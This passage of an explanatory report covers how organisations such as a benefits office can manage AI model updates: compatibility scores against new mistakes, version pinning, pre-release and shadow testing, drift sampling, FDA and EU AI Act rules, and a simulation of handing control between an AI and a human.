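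A small sacrifice can be worthwhile. Consider again the operator who relied on the old model for the 800 of 1,000 claims it got right and handled the other 200 alone with 90% accuracy, making 980 correct decisions in total. Suppose the supplier can offer either of two updates.

| | Ordinary update | Update trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI gets right | 850 | 840 |
| Compatibility score | 0.90 | 0.98 |
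| Correct team decisions before the operator relearns | 900 | 964 |
| Correct team decisions after the operator relearns | 985 | 984 |

If relearning takes 1,000 claims, the compatible update makes up for its disruption in 40 working days, compared with 160 for the ordinary one.

Later methods lose less accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Its method gives the new categories a head start during training and later removes it, so the model has to learn clearer distinctions for the old ones. The model also learns from the correct answers of both its predecessor and a new model trained in the ordinary way. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, new mistakes fell from 9.15% of the old-category images to 6.09%, which raises the compatibility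 score from about 0.88 to 0.92. Overall error barely changed, at 32.8% compared with 32.9%. A variant cut new mistakes slightly further, to 6.02%, but its overall error was 34.1%.

All these figures give every case equal weight, but an operator may rely on the AI for only some cases. Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases a particular user handles. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, but results varied widely. In one experiment with ten users, the trade-off improved by over 300% for one user and was slightly worse for three than with the general penalty.

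*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and Vemulapalli, 2024) proposed training an add-on for language models, called a compatibility adapter, that reduces new mistakes after an update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other approaches. One caps the rate of new mistakes during training, and the other keeps the old model running so that software can choose between both models' answers in each case. A benefits office that buys its software can't do any of this itself, but it can ask the supplier for the compatibility score.

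### Before release

An office first needs control over when updates arrive. With version pinning, the supplier keeps providing one fixed version until the office agrees to change it. The office should pin everything that affects the advice, including the cut-off, the instructions given to a language model and any search tool that finds documents for it. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies how replacing only the search tool can make results worse on individual queries. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes that banks give every policy, threshold and exception an owner and a version number, and record each amendment so that auditors can trace it. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not test it in a working bank.

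The office can then test the new version on the cases where its operators trust the old one. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an update makes an AI better overall at predicting which patients will return to hospital, but it introduces errors on elderly patients, for whom a doctor had learned to trust its predictions. Only a separate test on elderly patients would expose the problem.

In the benefits office, the manager could ask caseworkers which kinds of flags they accept quickly, then run the old and new versions on closed claims of those kinds. If the new version makes no mistakes on 60 randomly chosen claims that the old one got right, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate of new mistakes on such claims is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the office would need about 300 claims without a new mistake.

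Closed claims may not resemble current ones, so the office should also run the new version beside the old one for a while. Both versions assess each incoming claim, but caseworkers see only the old version's flags. If the flag is yes-or-no, the new version can make a new mistake only where the two disagree. In the ordinary-update example, they would disagree on 210 of 1,000 claims. The old version is right on 80 of these and the new one on 130. Investigating all 210 would reveal every new mistake and take seven working days at 15 minutes per claim. The office would still have to sample the claims where the versions agree, because both are wrong on 70 of them.

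The office can also use the trial to decide what to put in its notice to operators. If the notice says only "The model has been updated", caseworkers have a reason to doubt everything but do not know which habit to change. A more useful notice would be "Flags for shared bank accounts are now often wrong when the claimants are a couple". Bansal and colleagues warn that developers often cannot summarise an update in terms people understand, that an update may change too many things to relearn, and that experts have little time for repeated training. An office can avoid part of this problem by reporting error rates for familiar types of claim instead of explaining how the model works.

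Caseworkers may read a notice about an update without changing how they work. Before the release, they could practise on closed claims with the new version's flags, including some of its typical mistakes. If they still accept the couples' flags, the office should delay the release or have a second person check those claims. There is little evidence on how much practice people need. Of the 50 works on adaptive collaboration that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people and AI over more than one episode.

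If the release goes badly, the office can roll back to the old version, as long as the supplier still supports it and someone has kept its settings. The manager should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback and who can order it, because people who have just approved an update may be slow to admit that it failed. An early rollback also spares operators from learning which mistakes to expect from the new version and then having to readjust to the old one.

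Sheng and Lu tested a partial alternative that sends only the riskiest cases back to the old model. This could prevent some new mistakes without giving up the whole update. However, operators would receive advice from two models with different weaknesses, so the screen would have to show which model produced each recommendation.

### Watching for drift

Tests done before release can't detect later changes in the world, so people have to keep checking a sample of the AI's results. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that is checked this way. One AI writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a programme, and another, the judge, decides whether each is good enough to show. The judge assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read.

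Each week people review about 300 explanations, including some that the judge accepted at once, some it accepted after revision and some it rejected. The sample gives extra weight to new programmes, where drift is most likely. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority view counts as correct. The system raises an alert if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the individual raters' average. An alert leads to a revision of the judge's instructions, which a person must approve before release. Netflix keeps the previous instructions so it can revert to them.

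The rule allows for weeks when the examples are unusually hard, because raters disagree more and the acceptable range widens. This also makes the test most lenient when people are least sure of the answer. With only three raters, the standard deviation may also vary a lot by chance. The judge never triggered an alert during a five-week trial, so the response to an alert has not yet been tested live. Reviewers did find problems that the scores had missed, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures.

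Netflix monitors an AI that decides by itself, but a benefits office could check its AI's fraud flags in much the same way. A larger sample would let the office detect smaller drift. Suppose the AI is normally wrong on 10% of claims, and the office investigates a simple random sample each week. In a sample of 300 claims, it would expect 30 errors and might raise an alarm at 41, or about 14%. In a sample of 30, it would expect three errors and might raise an alarm at seven, or about 23%. Either rule would produce a false alarm in about 3% of weeks.

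| True error rate | Chance of an alarm with 300 claims a week | Chance of an alarm with 30 claims a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 3% | 3% |
| 12% | 21% | 6% |
| 15% | 76% | 15% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 39% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | 84% |

A weekly sample of 300 can therefore usually detect a rise of about five percentage points, but detecting a rise of two points would take about five weeks on average. Pooling four weeks of results would make a rise of two and a half points detectable, but would delay detection by a month. These figures are only a rough guide to Netflix's system, which does not use a simple random sample and compares the judge with human raters instead of with its own past results.

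At 15 minutes per claim, 300 checks would take ten working days and 30 would take one. A small office may have time for only the smaller sample, which would usually miss a doubling of the error rate in any given week. Even a sample of 300 can miss a change in one type of claim. If only 30 of the 300 involve shared bank accounts, the error rate on those could double without setting off an alarm. An office should therefore sample more heavily from the flags that caseworkers accept fastest, since nobody else is likely to find those mistakes.

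### What regulators require

Regulators have had to decide which updates need fresh approval. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the makers of medical devices obtain permission for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how this works for AI. A plan has three parts:

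- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover both updates that engineers make and continuous learning, in which the software changes itself. A change that does not follow the plan may need a new application.

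One of the FDA's examples, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker might plan to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. Even this improvement would change what staff need to know, because a nurse who has learned to discount the alarms should take them more seriously after the update.

According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the protocol should include plans for communication and user training. The FDA can also require labelling for safe use as a device changes, and MedTech Dive reports that labels should warn users that performance may change. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not make every update conditional on retraining users. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for communication,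 training or both "as needed". If an authorised plan includes training, a maker that skips it is no longer following the plan.

IMDRF wants the pass marks for updates to be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and it wants makers to have a way of stopping any change that fails. If a plan tests only overall accuracy, an update could pass and still make many mistakes that the old version didn't. Makers could guard against this by also requiring a minimum compatibility score for the cases where doctors rely on the AI most.

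The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A provider, usually the developer, must assess whether a system complies before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The provider must tell users about these planned changes in the instructions and limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

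Suppose the benefits office lowers the fraud system's cut-off from 70 to 60. If the provider assessed that range of settings from the start, the change is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, it is substantial if the new setting affects compliance, for example by making the system less accurate than the Act allows. If the office itself makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties. Drift does not count as a modification, because the software stays the same, but providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale.

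The Act does not specifically require operators to retrain or take a new test after an update. Its general rule that overseers must have the necessary competence and training arguably covers the version in use, so an office that never told its caseworkers about a major change would have trouble showing that it complied. These duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. American and European rules therefore require much closer scrutiny of the changed software than of the people who have to detect its mistakes.

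The rules may also need to change as medical devices begin to use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Changing who decides as risk changes

An organisation can also adjust the amount of human control as the risk changes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) simulates a project that switches between the AI working alone and a person directing the work with AI assistance and choosing how carefully to check it.

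The simulation assumes that each incident raises the rate of further incidents, with an effect that fades over time, because an AI that misreads a situation may base its next steps on the error. Yan and colleagues found some support for this in records of AI agents at work, where models that accounted for past incidents predicted later ones better than models that did not. They describe these analyses as exploratory.

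They then trained a controller to decide how urgently to hand over control. It used a record of recent incidents, in which older incidents counted for less, but had no access to the true level of risk. The score combined the quality of the work with penalties for labour, checking, instability and handovers. Higher scores, which are closer to zero, are better.

| Who controlled the project | Score when the AI started | Score when the human started |
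|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Human throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |
| Switching, without the fading memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switching, with the fading memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Near-ideal controller that knew the true risk | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching with memory gained 4.5 points over leaving the AI in charge and 1.4 points over leaving the human in charge. These gains closed 93% and 75% of the gaps between those two approaches and the near-ideal controller. Without the memory, switching did worse than leaving the human in charge.

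In projects that the AI started, the human was in control for 0.9% of the time when incidents were half as contagious as in the main simulation, 46% at the normal level, and 74% at one and a half times that level. The cost of labour mattered as much. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 75% to 125% of its normal level, the human's share of the time fell from 76% to 14%, although the danger from clustering was the same. Constant human control produced the best final quality and the least instability, and lost points mainly because it was expensive. An organisation that copied this method would have to justify the price it put on harm to other people.

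Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to decision support. The simulation assumes that human checking always makes an incident less likely to trigger others, and that the controller learns of incidents promptly, whereas a benefits office may take six weeks to discover a wrongful referral. The timing of each handover is partly random, so the method cannot serve as an emergency stop. The AI's policy also stays fixed, so the simulation does not test what happens after an update.

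A benefits office could still use the idea without letting the AI decide alone. After a cluster of wrong flags, caseworkers could assess every claim before seeing the AI's advice, then return to the usual procedure once wrong flags have been rare for a while. A new model should start under the stricter procedure, because a low rate of wrong flags from the old model is weak evidence that the new one will be reliable.

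### The cost of refusing updates

Pinning a version keeps operators' knowledge of it current, but it also keeps the version's faults. Hospitals would not have benefited from keeping the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases just because their doctors were familiar with it. IMDRF warns that slow approval can delay patients' access to important software updates. A pinned model can also become less accurate as the world changes, and it may be open to attack if it isn't patched.

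How long an office waits to install an update should depend on how much the update would improve decisions. If an update caused the same disruption as the ordinary one above but corrected a fault that had caused 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, it would make up the loss in 16 working days instead of 160. An office could reasonably hold back a small improvement and combine it with others, so that caseworkers relearn only once. It should install a fix for a serious fault quickly, and have people check the affected claims without the AI's advice until the tests are complete.

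Because of the AI Act, some organisations may wait too long to update. Its high-risk duties will generally not apply to systems already on the market when those duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities will eventually have to comply even if they do not change, but a private company could avoid the duties by keeping an old model. An organisation can set an expiry date for a pinned version, after which a named manager has to justify keeping it, so that the pin does not become permanent through neglect.
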